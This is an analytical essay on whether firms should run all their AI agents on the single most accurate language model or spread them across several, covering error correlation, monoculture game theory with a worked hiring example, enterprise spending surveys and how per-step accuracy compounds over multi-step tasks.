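# Why firms converge on the strongest AI model, and what diversity costs in accuracy

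## The choice between one best model and several

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks by reading documents, operating other software and deciding what to do next. Most companies pay to use models from developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rather than train their own. A company with many agents has to decide whether to run them all on the same model.

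AT&T already has nearly 500 agentic workflows in production and plans to triple that number next year, according to Gillin (2026), in *AT&T uses agentic AI to reinvent business processes from the ground up*. ITPro's *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* reports that Bill McDermott, who runs the software company ServiceNow, expects the average Fortune 500 company to have 2.5 agents per employee within two years. At that ratio, a firm of 400 people would have a thousand agents. ServiceNow sells tools for managing agents, so his forecast may be too high.

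Suppose an insurer of that size has agents that each settle a hundred claims a day. It has tested two models from different developers on old claims whose correct outcomes its staff already know. One model settles 95 in 100 correctly, and the other 92. These figures are made up, but the first is realistic. Gillin reports that AT&T lets agents work without human oversight only once their accuracy reaches the mid- to high 90s. The insurer can run all thousand agents on the first model, or it can use both models in one of several quite different ways.

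### The basic terms

Accuracy is the share of tasks a model completes correctly, which is 95% for the insurer's first model. The capability gap is the difference in accuracy between the strongest model and another one on the same tasks, here 3 percentage points. The strongest model is the one that is most accurate on the work in question, so a model that leads the public rankings may be the weaker one on insurance claims.

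If all thousand agents run on one model, the insurer has a monoculture. The word comes from farming, where a single pathogen can ruin a field of identical plants, and Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, apply it to many decision-makers who rely on the same algorithm. Uravation, a Japanese AI training and consulting company, comes close to a monoculture. It built all 62 of its agents with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent tool, according to ITmedia's *社内9部門、62体のエージェントをどう運用？*, but Anthropic offers several models and the agents need not all use the same one. If the insurer ran five hundred agents on one developer's model and five hundred on another's, it would have a polyculture.

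A common fault is a defect that affects every agent running on a model at once. For example, if a developer's update makes the model misread dates written day first, every agent running on it will misread them. An outage is also a common fault, and so is a model's tendency to accept any document that looks official.

Error correlation measures how much more often two models make routine mistakes on the same items than they would if their errors were independent. If both of the insurer's models tend to make mistakes on handwritten invoices, their errors correlate.

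Accuracy figures give no hint of this. Here are three models on the same ten tasks, each with eight right:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |
| Model B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |
| Model C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 80% |

A and B share all their errors, while A and C share none. If errors were independent, the overlap would fall in between, and two models that are each wrong on 20% of tasks would both be wrong on 4%. The share of tasks on which every model in a set is wrong is the co-failure rate, written β. It is 20% for A and B and zero for A and C. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that a system that picks one of its models' answers can never be right more often than 1 − β, because on the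 remaining tasks none of the answers is right. For A and B that ceiling is 80%, which either model reaches alone. For A and C it is 100%, but reaching it would take an oracle, an imaginary selector that always picks a correct answer when any model has given one.

Scoring answers only as right or wrong doesn't show whether two models that fail on the same task gave the same wrong answer. Matching wrong answers are worse than different ones, because agreement looks like confirmation. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both erred. On one set of questions the models did so about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Buying models from different developers therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent, and *Inferred Generative-Process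 Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that a count of providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

### Splitting, combining and checking

The simplest way to use two models is to split the claims between them. Each claim still goes to one agent on one model, so the insurer pays for one answer per claim, but accuracy falls on every kind of claim where the second model is weaker. The overall loss is the share of claims moved to the second model multiplied by the accuracy gap between the two. If half the claims move from a model that is 95% accurate to one that is 92% accurate, overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points, to 93.5%. On 100,000 claims a day, that means 1,500 extra mistakes every day, even when nothing unusual happens. If the insurer holds to a standard like AT&T's, the 92% model may also not qualify to work unsupervised, and the insurer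 would then have to pay human reviewers as well.

Companies that split work between models often do it by type of task. Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, uses smaller, tuned models for repeated, well-defined jobs, such as matching freelancers to clients, and larger ones for open-ended work, its head of platform engineering told Marshall (2026) in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*. Adobe's marketing agent uses a cheaper model to select the relevant context before sending the prompt to a larger one. A split like this may reduce accuracy only slightly, since a smaller model can be almost as accurate as a larger one on the easy part. But it also gives little protection, because if all the matching runs on one small model, a fault in that model still stops all of it.

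Firms can also combine models in an ensemble, where several models process the same claim and a vote, a selection or a synthesis turns their answers into one. Three models at similar prices cost about three times as much per claim as one, and accuracy can rise or fall. Models A and C in the table disagree on four of the ten tasks, and a vote between the two cannot settle any of them. A third model would break the ties, correctly or not. On other tasks, two weaker models that make the same mistake will outvote a stronger one that is right. Whether a vote is more accurate than its best member depends on how accurate the members are and how much their errors overlap.

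Adding agents does little if they all run on the same model. In a forecasting experiment from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents on one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were 67.6% accurate (±5 points), compared with 70.2% for one agent alone.

In the last arrangement, one model settles each claim and another checks it. The insurer pays for a second reading, which helps only if the checker errs on different claims. Suppose A settles and B checks. B makes the same two mistakes as A and approves both, so the insurer has paid for two readings and accuracy is still 80%. If C checks instead, it objects rightly to A's answers on tasks 3 and 7 and wrongly to those on tasks 5 and 9. Somebody then has to review four of the ten claims to find out which objections are right.

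When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same wrong answer itself. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar problem in software, where having one model write, defend and test the same code leads to a class of defect that no stage is well placed to detect. The same concern applies to Uravation, which used one tool to build the five agents that divide up programming, code review, security checks and testing in its development department.

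### A better average, or fewer total failures

Advocates of mixing models often conflate two benefits, a better match of models to tasks and fewer systematic biases. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) claims both, and compares a firm that relies on one provider to a hiring manager who recruits from a single institution. The comparison does not address whether other providers' models are as good.

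One benefit of using several models is higher average accuracy. Combining and checking can provide this, but splitting the work cannot unless the second model is better at some part of it. The other benefit is a lower chance that everything fails together, which splitting provides rather well.

Suppose that each of the insurer's two models goes down one day in a hundred, independently of the other. With a monoculture, all thousand agents are idle on 1% of days, or three or four times a year. With an even split, half of them are idle on about 2% of days, and all of them on one day in ten thousand, about once in 27 years. The average number of idle agents is ten in both cases, so splitting makes the typical outage smaller and outages more frequent, without reducing the average amount of failure.

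That is worth something only if losing everything costs more than twice as much as losing half. This may be true for an insurer, because with 500 agents working it can settle the urgent claims and let the rest wait a day, but with none it can't settle even the urgent ones. The loss avoided this way is the decorrelation benefit. If the loss grew in proportion to the number of idle agents, the insurer would get nothing in return for its 1,500 extra mistakes a day.

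A firm that wants protection from outages can keep a second model in reserve instead of spreading its work across several. Abnormal AI, an email security company, describes this approach in *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness*. Its system retries a model after a temporary failure, and if the model keeps failing, fallback models continue the investigation. The first-choice model still does the work on a normal day, so the firm loses almost no accuracy. However, the system switches models only when it detects a failure, so it would not switch if a model kept answering promptly but wrongly.

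There is a limit to what numbers can do against errors that agents share, and Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put it in a formula. They consider N trading agents and take the part of each agent's behaviour that does not respond to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. Call its variance σ² and the average correlation between two agents ρ. The variance of the group's average is then

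(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the group grows, while the second stays constant. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 55% of a single agent's with ten agents and 50% with a million. Only a lower ρ or a smaller σ² (agents that vary less to begin with) reduces the second term, and using different models lowers ρ only to the extent that they behave differently.

Some faults would persist even if a firm changed models. In one of their simulated markets, Ross and colleagues gave every agent false commentary claiming that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high. They ran the market separately with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With neutral commentary, every order from all three models moved the price in the right direction. With the false commentary, the share fell to 54%, 42% and 68% respectively. The experiment did not directly test a polyculture,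 because no market mixed the three models. But the commentary misled each model on its own, so a mix would probably have given little protection. An insurer that gives two models the same corrupted customer file has the same problem, because both rely on the same bad information.

### Diversity inside a firm and across firms

The discussion so far has been about how one company arranges its own agents, but much of the research on monoculture is about many companies using the same model. Diversity within companies doesn't guarantee diversity across an industry, or vice versa. If ten insurers each relied on a single model, and no two chose the same one, the industry would be diverse but every insurer would be exposed to the failures of its own model. If all ten split their agents between the same two models, each insurer would be diverse internally but the industry would depend on two suppliers.

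*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) gives an example of the problem inside a firm. In its investment system, 21 agents construct portfolios by different methods and another acts as chief investment officer. If they all share one base model, apparent diversification across the 21 methods can become "a single hidden bet". The risk arises mainly when agents judge one another's work, because the portfolio calculations use fixed formulas. The investor who owns the system bears any loss and can reduce the risk, for instance by using a different model family for each category of method.

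When firms share a model, much of the harm falls on people outside those firms. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who rank the same applicants and each interview the top quarter. If every employer uses the same model, three quarters of the applicants get no interview anywhere, however many employers there are. With 20 employers, that share fell to around 20% when each used a model picked at random, but it would be only about 0.3% if they ranked independently. An employer who looks only at its own hires has no particular reason to notice that some applicants get no interview anywhere.

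A firm also cannot fix the wider problem alone. National Australia Bank has given more than 40,000 staff an assistant that runs on an Anthropic platform, according to iTnews' *NAB deploys AI for staff called 'Ruby' that is built on Anthropic*. A fault at Anthropic could disrupt a bank in Australia and a consultancy in Japan at the same time, and each firm controls only how much of its own work would stop.

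Seven cases test different parts of the choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan's formal model of two hiring firms tests whether each can be right to adopt the more accurate algorithm while both end up worse off. The market for models shows how far company buyers follow the strongest one, and the experience of firms that change or add a provider shows the drawbacks of doing so. Redundant software is a much older case, in which programmers write several versions of the same program and let them vote. It tests whether three versions beat one good one. Experiments with language models similarly compare a mix of models with repeated answers from the best one. Measurements of shared failure test the underlying assumption that different models err on different tasks. The last case, a company that splits its agents between two models, tests the drawbacks and benefits of diversity in daily work.

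## Why two firms adopt the same better algorithm

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each have one post to fill and compete for the same applicants. Each firm can have its own staff rank the applicants, or it can buy a ranking from a vendor whose algorithm is more accurate. The vendor sells the same ranking to everyone. Kleinberg and Raghavan found that buying can be the right decision for each firm, whatever the other does, and still leave both with weaker hires than if the vendor had never existed. The model includes no outages, bad updates or other shared faults, so none of the loss comes from them.

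### How the model works

Each applicant has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. A firm sees only a ranking, which is the true order with some errors. The private rankings made by each firm's staff are equally accurate and independent of each other, so one firm's staff may overrate somebody whom the other's staff pass over. The algorithm's shared ranking is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same errors. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top person on its list, and the second takes the top person still available on its own list. Applicants accept any offer they get.

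Kleinberg and Raghavan write θH for the accuracy of the private rankings and θA for that of the shared one. Their result rests on two conditions, and they call one of them a preference for the first position. Take two independent rankings of equal accuracy, π and σ, and write π₁ and π₂ for the values of the people π puts first and second. The condition is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.

The condition is that the person at the top of a list is worth more on average than the next one down, even when an equally good list has someone else at the top. It can fail because the disagreement is evidence against the top choice, and with some kinds of error that evidence is strong enough to cancel the advantage. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a committee with two posts to fill, which ranks the applicants and hires its favourite. For the other post, it can take the runner-up or meet again the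 next day and rank everyone afresh. If the condition holds, it should meet again.

The other condition is a preference for weaker competition. A firm that hires second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave the best people behind. If π and τ are private rankings and σ is a more accurate one, then

E[top of π once σ₁ has gone] < E[top of π once τ₁ has gone].

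By Theorem 1, if both conditions hold, then for any θH there is some θA > θH at which sharing is a strictly dominant strategy, meaning that each firm does better by sharing whatever the other does. Yet at that θA, the two hires would be worth more in total if both firms had stayed private.

To prove it, Kleinberg and Raghavan start with a shared ranking exactly as accurate as the private ones and improve it gradually. At the start, a firm whose rival shares would rather stay private, because an independent list is worth something and the shared list is no more accurate. Once the shared ranking is nearly perfect, the firm would rather share. Somewhere in between, it is indifferent. Write U_A and U_H for the expected value of the first hire with a shared and a private ranking, and U_AH for the expected value of the second hire when the first firm shared and the second stayed private (and likewise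 for the other pairs). At the point of indifference,

U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH.

The left side is the total when both firms share. Because firms prefer weaker competition, U_AH is less than U_HH, so the right side is less than U_H + U_HH, the total when both stay private. Both firms are therefore worse off sharing. If the shared ranking improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than if they had stayed private, because the totals change smoothly. A firm whose rival stays private also prefers the shared ranking, which is more accurate than a private one and just as independent of the rival's list.

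Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can lengthen every driver's journey.

### A worked example

Suppose three applicants, Ada, Ben and Cal, are worth 2, 1 and 0. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, in which a ranking with d pairs of people in the wrong order has a probability proportional to w^d. A smaller w means a more accurate ranking. Let w be 0.5 for the private rankings and 0.46 for the shared one.

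| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Private | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Ben, Cal | 0 | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| Ada, Cal, Ben | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Ben, Ada, Cal | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| Ben, Cal, Ada | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| Cal, Ada, Ben | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| Cal, Ben, Ada | 3 | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The shared ranking puts Ada first 59.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a private ranking. The firm that hires first therefore gets 1.472 on average from the shared ranking and 1.429 from a private one.

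If both firms share, the firm that hires second gets the vendor's runner-up. Ada and Cal are equally likely to be the runner-up, so that person is worth exactly 1 on average. This stays true however accurate the ranking becomes, so a better shared algorithm helps only the firm that hires first. If both stay private, the firm that hires second gets 1.054, because its own favourite is often still available.

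Each firm has an even chance of going first, so its expected value is the average of the two positions:

| | The other firm shares | The other firm stays private |
|---|---|---|
| This firm shares | 1.236 | 1.277 |
| This firm stays private | 1.229 | 1.241 |

Each firm does better by sharing, whatever the other does, so both share and get 1.236 each. That is just under half a percent less than the 1.241 each would get if both stayed private. The combined value of the two hires is highest, at 2.51, when one firm shares and the other stays private, compared with 2.48 if both stay private and 2.47 if both share. But the firm that stays private then gets 1.229, the worst result in the table, so neither has a reason to be that firm.

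The loss appears only over a narrow range of accuracy. If the shared ranking put Ada first less than about 59.3% of the time, one firm would use it and the other would do better with its own list. Above about 60.5%, both firms do better sharing than if both used their own lists. So both firms adopt the shared ranking once it is little more than two percentage points more accurate than their own, and the loss disappears at about three and a half points. The total is still highest when only one firm uses the shared ranking, until that ranking puts Ada first about 64% of the time.

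In other versions of the model, the loss is similar or somewhat larger. With normally distributed errors and three applicants whose values are spread evenly around zero, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4%. With three firms and four applicants, each firm got about 0.551 by sharing an algorithm and would have got 0.552 if all had used private evaluations. Kleinberg and Raghavan can also construct cases in which the hires' total value is positive if firms rank well but negative in the equilibrium where both firms share, because an employee can cost more than he or she produces.

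Whether a firm gains from an independent ranking also depends on the kind of error. Rankings from the Mallows model always meet both conditions. But under Plackett-Luce, another standard model, a firm gains nothing from an independent ranking and should use the most accurate one it can get. In one test with 15 applicants and errors from a Laplace distribution, which produces large errors more often than a normal distribution, a firm did better sharing its rival's ranking than using an equally accurate one of its own.

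### How large the loss can be

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that the best total the firms could reach together is at most twice their total in the worst equilibrium, for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no firm would gain by changing its own choice alone. The ratio of the two totals is called the price of anarchy, and in the example above it is 2.505/2.472, or about 1.014. (Jon Kleinberg, who wrote the original model with Raghavan, is a different person.)

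The argument compares an equilibrium with the best possible arrangement. In the equilibrium, some of the people a firm would hire in the best arrangement have already gone to a firm ahead of it in the queue. If those people account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the equilibrium already includes that half. If they don't, at least half of the total value comes from people whom firms could still hire by switching to the rankings they use in the best arrangement. No firm in an equilibrium wants to switch, so the people the firms already hire must be worth at least as much.

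This proof assumes that no applicant has negative value, which excludes Kleinberg and Raghavan's most extreme cases. It also assumes that, with everyone else's position held fixed, a ranking is at least as likely to put two applicants in the right order as in the wrong one. The Mallows rankings in the example and rankings with independent normal errors both meet this condition, but a biased ranking may not. If the right order is only 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², which is 5 when δ is 0.5. With no restriction on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

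A limit of 2 still allows firms to lose half of what they could have had. In the example that comes close to this limit, the firms choose between two shared rankings. The best arrangement has them all using the same one, but they have all settled on the other, so the example isn't really about diversity.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) compares a market where many firms share one algorithm with a market where each firm scores applicants independently. Each firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best. If the firms share an algorithm, each applicant has a single score, so one unlucky error shuts a good applicant out everywhere. When firms score independently, an applicant needs only one high score to get a job. With many firms, almost everyone gets a lucky score somewhere, so luck makes little difference and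 who gets hired depends on true value.

Peng and Garg prove that when many firms score applicants independently, they come close to hiring the best possible set of people. This holds if very large errors are rare enough, as they are under a normal distribution. Adding firms doesn't correct a shared algorithm's errors, so with enough firms, independent scores lead to better hires even if each one is much less accurate than the shared algorithm. Applicants may still prefer a shared algorithm, because an offer from one firm then means an offer from all, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm.

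The proviso about large errors is essential. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, consider errors with a long tail, where an evaluator occasionally overrates somebody wildly, as when an agent reads two years' experience on a CV as twenty. With enough firms, most of the people who get jobs are those whom some firm has wildly overrated, and a strong applicant is hardly more likely to be one of them than a weak one. As the number of firms grows, all applicants' chances of getting a job become equal.

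They also simulated 2,000 students competing for 1,000 college places. Adding colleges made admissions more accurate when errors had a fixed maximum size, but more random when errors were long-tailed. With exponentially distributed errors, which fall between these two cases, the number of colleges made little difference. Whether diversity helps firms therefore depends on the size of their worst errors as well as on whether their errors are independent.

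### Objections to the case for diversity

Raghavan himself co-wrote the most sustained defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). He and Hedden accept the earlier results but give three reasons to doubt that these matter much in practice.

They point out that both the two-firm model and Peng and Garg's market assume that firms make independent errors when they don't share an algorithm. Real evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. Hiring managers overrate attractive people and underrate those with foreign accents, and algorithms train on overlapping data and read the same CVs. The more the errors overlap, the less a firm gains by having its own evaluator. Measurements of language models, covered in a later section, support this.

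Their next reason is that firms can stop using a shared algorithm. Peng and Garg compare a market in which everyone must share an algorithm with one in which nobody does. In a real market, a firm that sees all its rivals using one algorithm will look for good people whom the algorithm misses if the search is profitable. An algorithm that keeps all its customers must be accurate enough to make such a search unprofitable. This is a fair point, and the limit of 2 supports it, but it doesn't remove the loss in the worked example, where each firm is free to leave and would do worse if it did.

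The third reason is the strongest, I mean the one that changes the comparison most: a shared algorithm can itself combine many evaluations.

 

One simulation tested this with 1,000 candidates, whose true values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each evaluation added an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version all firms used the same single evaluation, in another each firm had its own, and in the third all firms used the average of those separate evaluations. Over 1,000 runs, the shared average produced the best hires. Separate evaluations did slightly worse, and the single shared evaluation did somewhat worse than that. The order was the same whether firms took turns hiring one person each or filled ten jobs each at the same time.

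The average does well because every hire then draws on everything the firms know. With 25 firms, averaging cuts the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.1. A firm that uses its own evaluation still has an error of 0.5, and only the market as a whole benefits from the variety. So if one system contains enough independent judgments, all the firms can use it and lose nothing. But somebody has to pay for those judgments, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that collecting the opinion of every hiring manager might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

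They also reply to the worry that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, sharing a model left more applicants without an interview anywhere. But a person can attend several interviews and take only one job. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm, although they may be different people.

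Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by an argument for diversity that doesn't depend on rivalry. People who share information may all give up on a good option after a few unlucky results. In another of their simulations, people take turns choosing between two options, always picking the one with the better record so far. When everyone sees the same record, the group more often fails to gather enough evidence to identify the better option. Separate groups that keep their own records are unlikely to all have the same bad luck. The same could happen with language models if every firm dropped one after the same poor reviews and nobody noticed when it improved. A firm can avoid this by occasionally testing other models, without using them for its daily work.

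### What applies to language models

The loss in the two-firm model arises because only one firm can hire Ada. Without that constraint, the paradox disappears. If the insurer from the previous section uses the same model as a competitor, its agents still settle 95 claims in 100 correctly, because the competitor's agents don't affect its results. Switching to a model that is 92% accurate would only add mistakes. Most routine office work is like this, so the theorem gives firms no reason to avoid the strongest model for it.

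Firms have reason to make different choices when they use models to pursue the same scarce thing, such as a recruit, an underpriced share or a drug compound. Hedden and Raghavan note that only one company can patent a given compound, so drug companies with the same algorithm have good reason not to chase the same top result. They see a similar tension in generative AI, where users want the best content but also need to stand out from competitors, and cite Raghavan's 2024 game-theoretic analysis of it.

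A firm can gain far more by choosing differently from its rival than it loses by using a less accurate model. Suppose two publishers each ask a model to name a new magazine. A good name earns 100, but if both choose the same name they split the 100. Assume that a model gives both publishers the same name, that different models give different names, and that the two models produce a good name 95% and 92% of the time. If both publishers use the stronger model, each can expect 47.5. If one switches to the weaker model, it can expect 92, and the other can expect 95. Switching would be worthwhile even if the weaker model produced a good name only half the time. Competition therefore leads these publishers to use different models. It led the firms in the hiring example to use the same one because a firm that hired second could still take the next person on the list.

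Unlike either of two rivals, a company that fills both posts itself gets the total. In the worked example, it would therefore choose the mixed arrangement and collect 2.51, though neither rival had any reason to bring that arrangement about. It would go on mixing until the capability gap reached about seven points. This supports diversity inside a firm, but only for work in which agents choose from a common pool, such as when two recruiting agents search the same set of applicants. Even there, the company might do better by combining the two rankings before hiring anyone.

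Two firms that use the same language model also share less than the theorem assumes. In the two-firm model, both buyers receive an identical list. In practice, firms usually give a language model different instructions and documents, and it may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so their lists will overlap without matching. A private ranking in the theorem belongs to one firm, but anyone can buy the second-best language model, so a firm that switches to it gains independence only until its rivals do the same. Information that rivals lack, such as a firm's own records of how past hires turned out, is harder for them to copy, and the firm can give it to the strongest model.

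## How far company buyers follow the strongest model

If company buyers converge on the strongest model, they should shift their spending when a better one appears. Between 2023 and 2026 they shifted a lot of it, though surveys disagree about how much. But most large firms now pay several developers at once, and much routine work goes to models well short of the best.

### Where the money went

The longest series of estimates comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025 for *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. They asked what share of each company's AI work ran on each model, weighted the answers by the size of the system, and checked the results against published accounts where they could. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026)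 draws on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers in September 2026, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. The table shows estimated shares of what companies pay to call models from their own software. OpenAI's 2024 figure comes from a passage in the 2024 edition that Willison (2024) quotes.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 34% | 27% | 31% |
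| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | 7% | – | 21% | 9% |

One company led the market at the start of the period and another led at the end, each with about half the market. That is what one would expect if buyers follow the best model rather than stay with their first supplier. In the passage Willison quotes, Menlo attributes part of Anthropic's early gain to firms that moved from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the strongest model.

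Market shares can change without many firms switching. When Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical leaders in mid-2025, only 11% had changed vendor in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider and 23% had not changed models at all. Yet Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI in usage. Spending on model access had grown from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months, so more than half of it was new. A developer that wins most of the new work can take the lead without taking existing customers from its rivals. Firms did upgrade quickly. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users were on Claude Sonnet 4, and the share on Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%.

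*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%, compared with Menlo's estimate of 27% two months earlier. The figure comes from Andreessen Horowitz's (a16z) survey of 100 senior executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. a16z has invested in OpenAI, and both a16z and Menlo found that a company they had invested in held the largest share.

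The results differ partly because the surveys cover different companies. The a16z survey covers only very large companies and leaves out coding startups, while Menlo's includes startups. The a16z sample was also not random, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may over-represent firms that are ahead in using AI. Their respondents expected OpenAI's share to slip only to 53% in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

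Payment records show which AI companies firms buy from without relying on what people report. Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, tracks more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a firm as an adopter if it pays anything for AI in a given month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In January 2026, 19.5% of these businesses paid Anthropic and 35.9% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. Anthropic moved ahead in April. By October, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was third at 6.3%, according to Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

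OpenAI still led in March 2026 in a panel of about 500 respondents run by Enterprise Technology Research, a market research firm. In the panel, 56% of companies used OpenAI and planned to keep using it, compared with 48% for Claude and 40% for Google's Gemini. A year earlier, Claude had 21% and Gemini 27%. These figures come from SaaStr, a site for software companies, which took them from the *Wall Street Journal*.

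The sources disagree about who leads, partly because they count different things, but all show Anthropic gaining quickly. Wang et al. and Enterprise Technology Research both link much of that gain to coding.

Spending shares also mainly reflect the choices of a small group of buyers. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from companies, and that most of this 1% are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. The typical firm on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, compared with about $10,200 for a firm in the top 1%.

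### Several suppliers, one for each job

Wang and colleagues found that 81% of their respondents used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year before. This is compatible with OpenAI taking 56% of the money, because the 81% is a share of firms and the 56% is a share of dollars. The companies in the survey spent about $7 million each on language models. A firm that paid OpenAI $4 million, Anthropic $2 million and Google $1 million would be using three families, with 57% of its spending going to OpenAI.

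The 81% also includes models that a firm is only testing. Counting testing raises the share of firms using Anthropic's models from 44%, who had them in production, to 63%. Wang and colleagues also use "model families" for successive generations of OpenAI's models, so some firms may have reached three families with models from fewer than three developers.

Ramp's figures show that businesses now commonly pay two AI developers. In October 2026, 56.8% of businesses paid for some kind of AI. The shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses paid both, or about half of those that paid for AI. The same calculation for January gives a minimum of 18%. A firm counts as paying even if only one employee has a subscription.

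Paying two developers doesn't protect a particular piece of work if the firm uses only one of them for it. In the a16z survey, OpenAI led in general chatbots, searching company knowledge and customer support, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. This pattern suggests many firms choose one developer for each type of work. Wang and colleagues do not report how many firms use two models for the same task.

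If the insurer used one developer's model to settle claims, another's to write software and a third's to answer customers, it would be among the 81%. A fault in the claims model would not stop the insurer's programming or customer service, but it would still affect every agent settling claims, as with Upwork's matching.

Using a different model for each task can make stoppages more common when one task feeds into another. For example, each claim might pass from an agent that talks to the customer to one that settles the claim and then to one that makes the payment. If all three agents run on one model that is down on 1% of days, the process stops on 1% of days. If they run on three models that each go down independently on 1% of days, it stops on about 3%.

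Firms lose no accuracy by choosing the strongest model for each type of work, so they would do it even if they never thought about shared faults. The 81% figure is therefore poor evidence that firms are willing to give up accuracy for diversity.

Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made and built the rest. When a firm buys an application, the vendor usually picks the model or offers a choice of several, and a firm that buys from three vendors may get the same model in all three products. Vendors can also speed up convergence. The coding tool Cursor offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet as soon as Anthropic released it, and Tully and colleagues count this among the reasons Cursor gained on GitHub Copilot, which depended on Microsoft's choice of partners.

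### Why a small gap matters for agents

In the insurer's case, a gap of 3 points meant three more mistakes in every hundred claims. For an agent that takes many steps, an even smaller gap per step can determine whether it usually finishes the job. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, the agent completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
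|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 97% | 74% | 22% | 5% |

Over 50 steps, a 2-point gap in accuracy per step becomes a 39-point gap in the share of tasks completed. A firm that moved half of such work from a model with 99% accuracy per step to one with 97% would complete about 41% of its tasks instead of 61%.

This is only an illustration, and it is too pessimistic about agents that can correct themselves. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. Suppose both models correct four out of five of their errors before they cause harm. The share of steps that stay wrong then falls to 0.2% for the stronger model and 0.6% for the weaker one, and they complete 90% and 74% of 50-step tasks, a gap of 16 points.

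But the stronger model may also be better at noticing its own mistakes. If the weaker model catches only half of its errors, it completes 47% of tasks, and the gap between the two is 43 points, wider than with no correction. Recovery also depends on the task, because an agent that has paid the wrong person can't fix the mistake just by trying again.

Errors are not independent either, since an agent that has misunderstood a task will probably get many of its steps wrong. A model that gets 99% of steps right on 19 tasks out of 20 but only 59% on the twentieth averages 97% per step. It completes about 57% of 50-step tasks, compared with 22% if its errors were independent, because most of them fall on tasks it was going to fail anyway. A firm that wants to know how much it would lose by using a weaker model should therefore count finished tasks, because step accuracy alone doesn't determine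 how many get finished.

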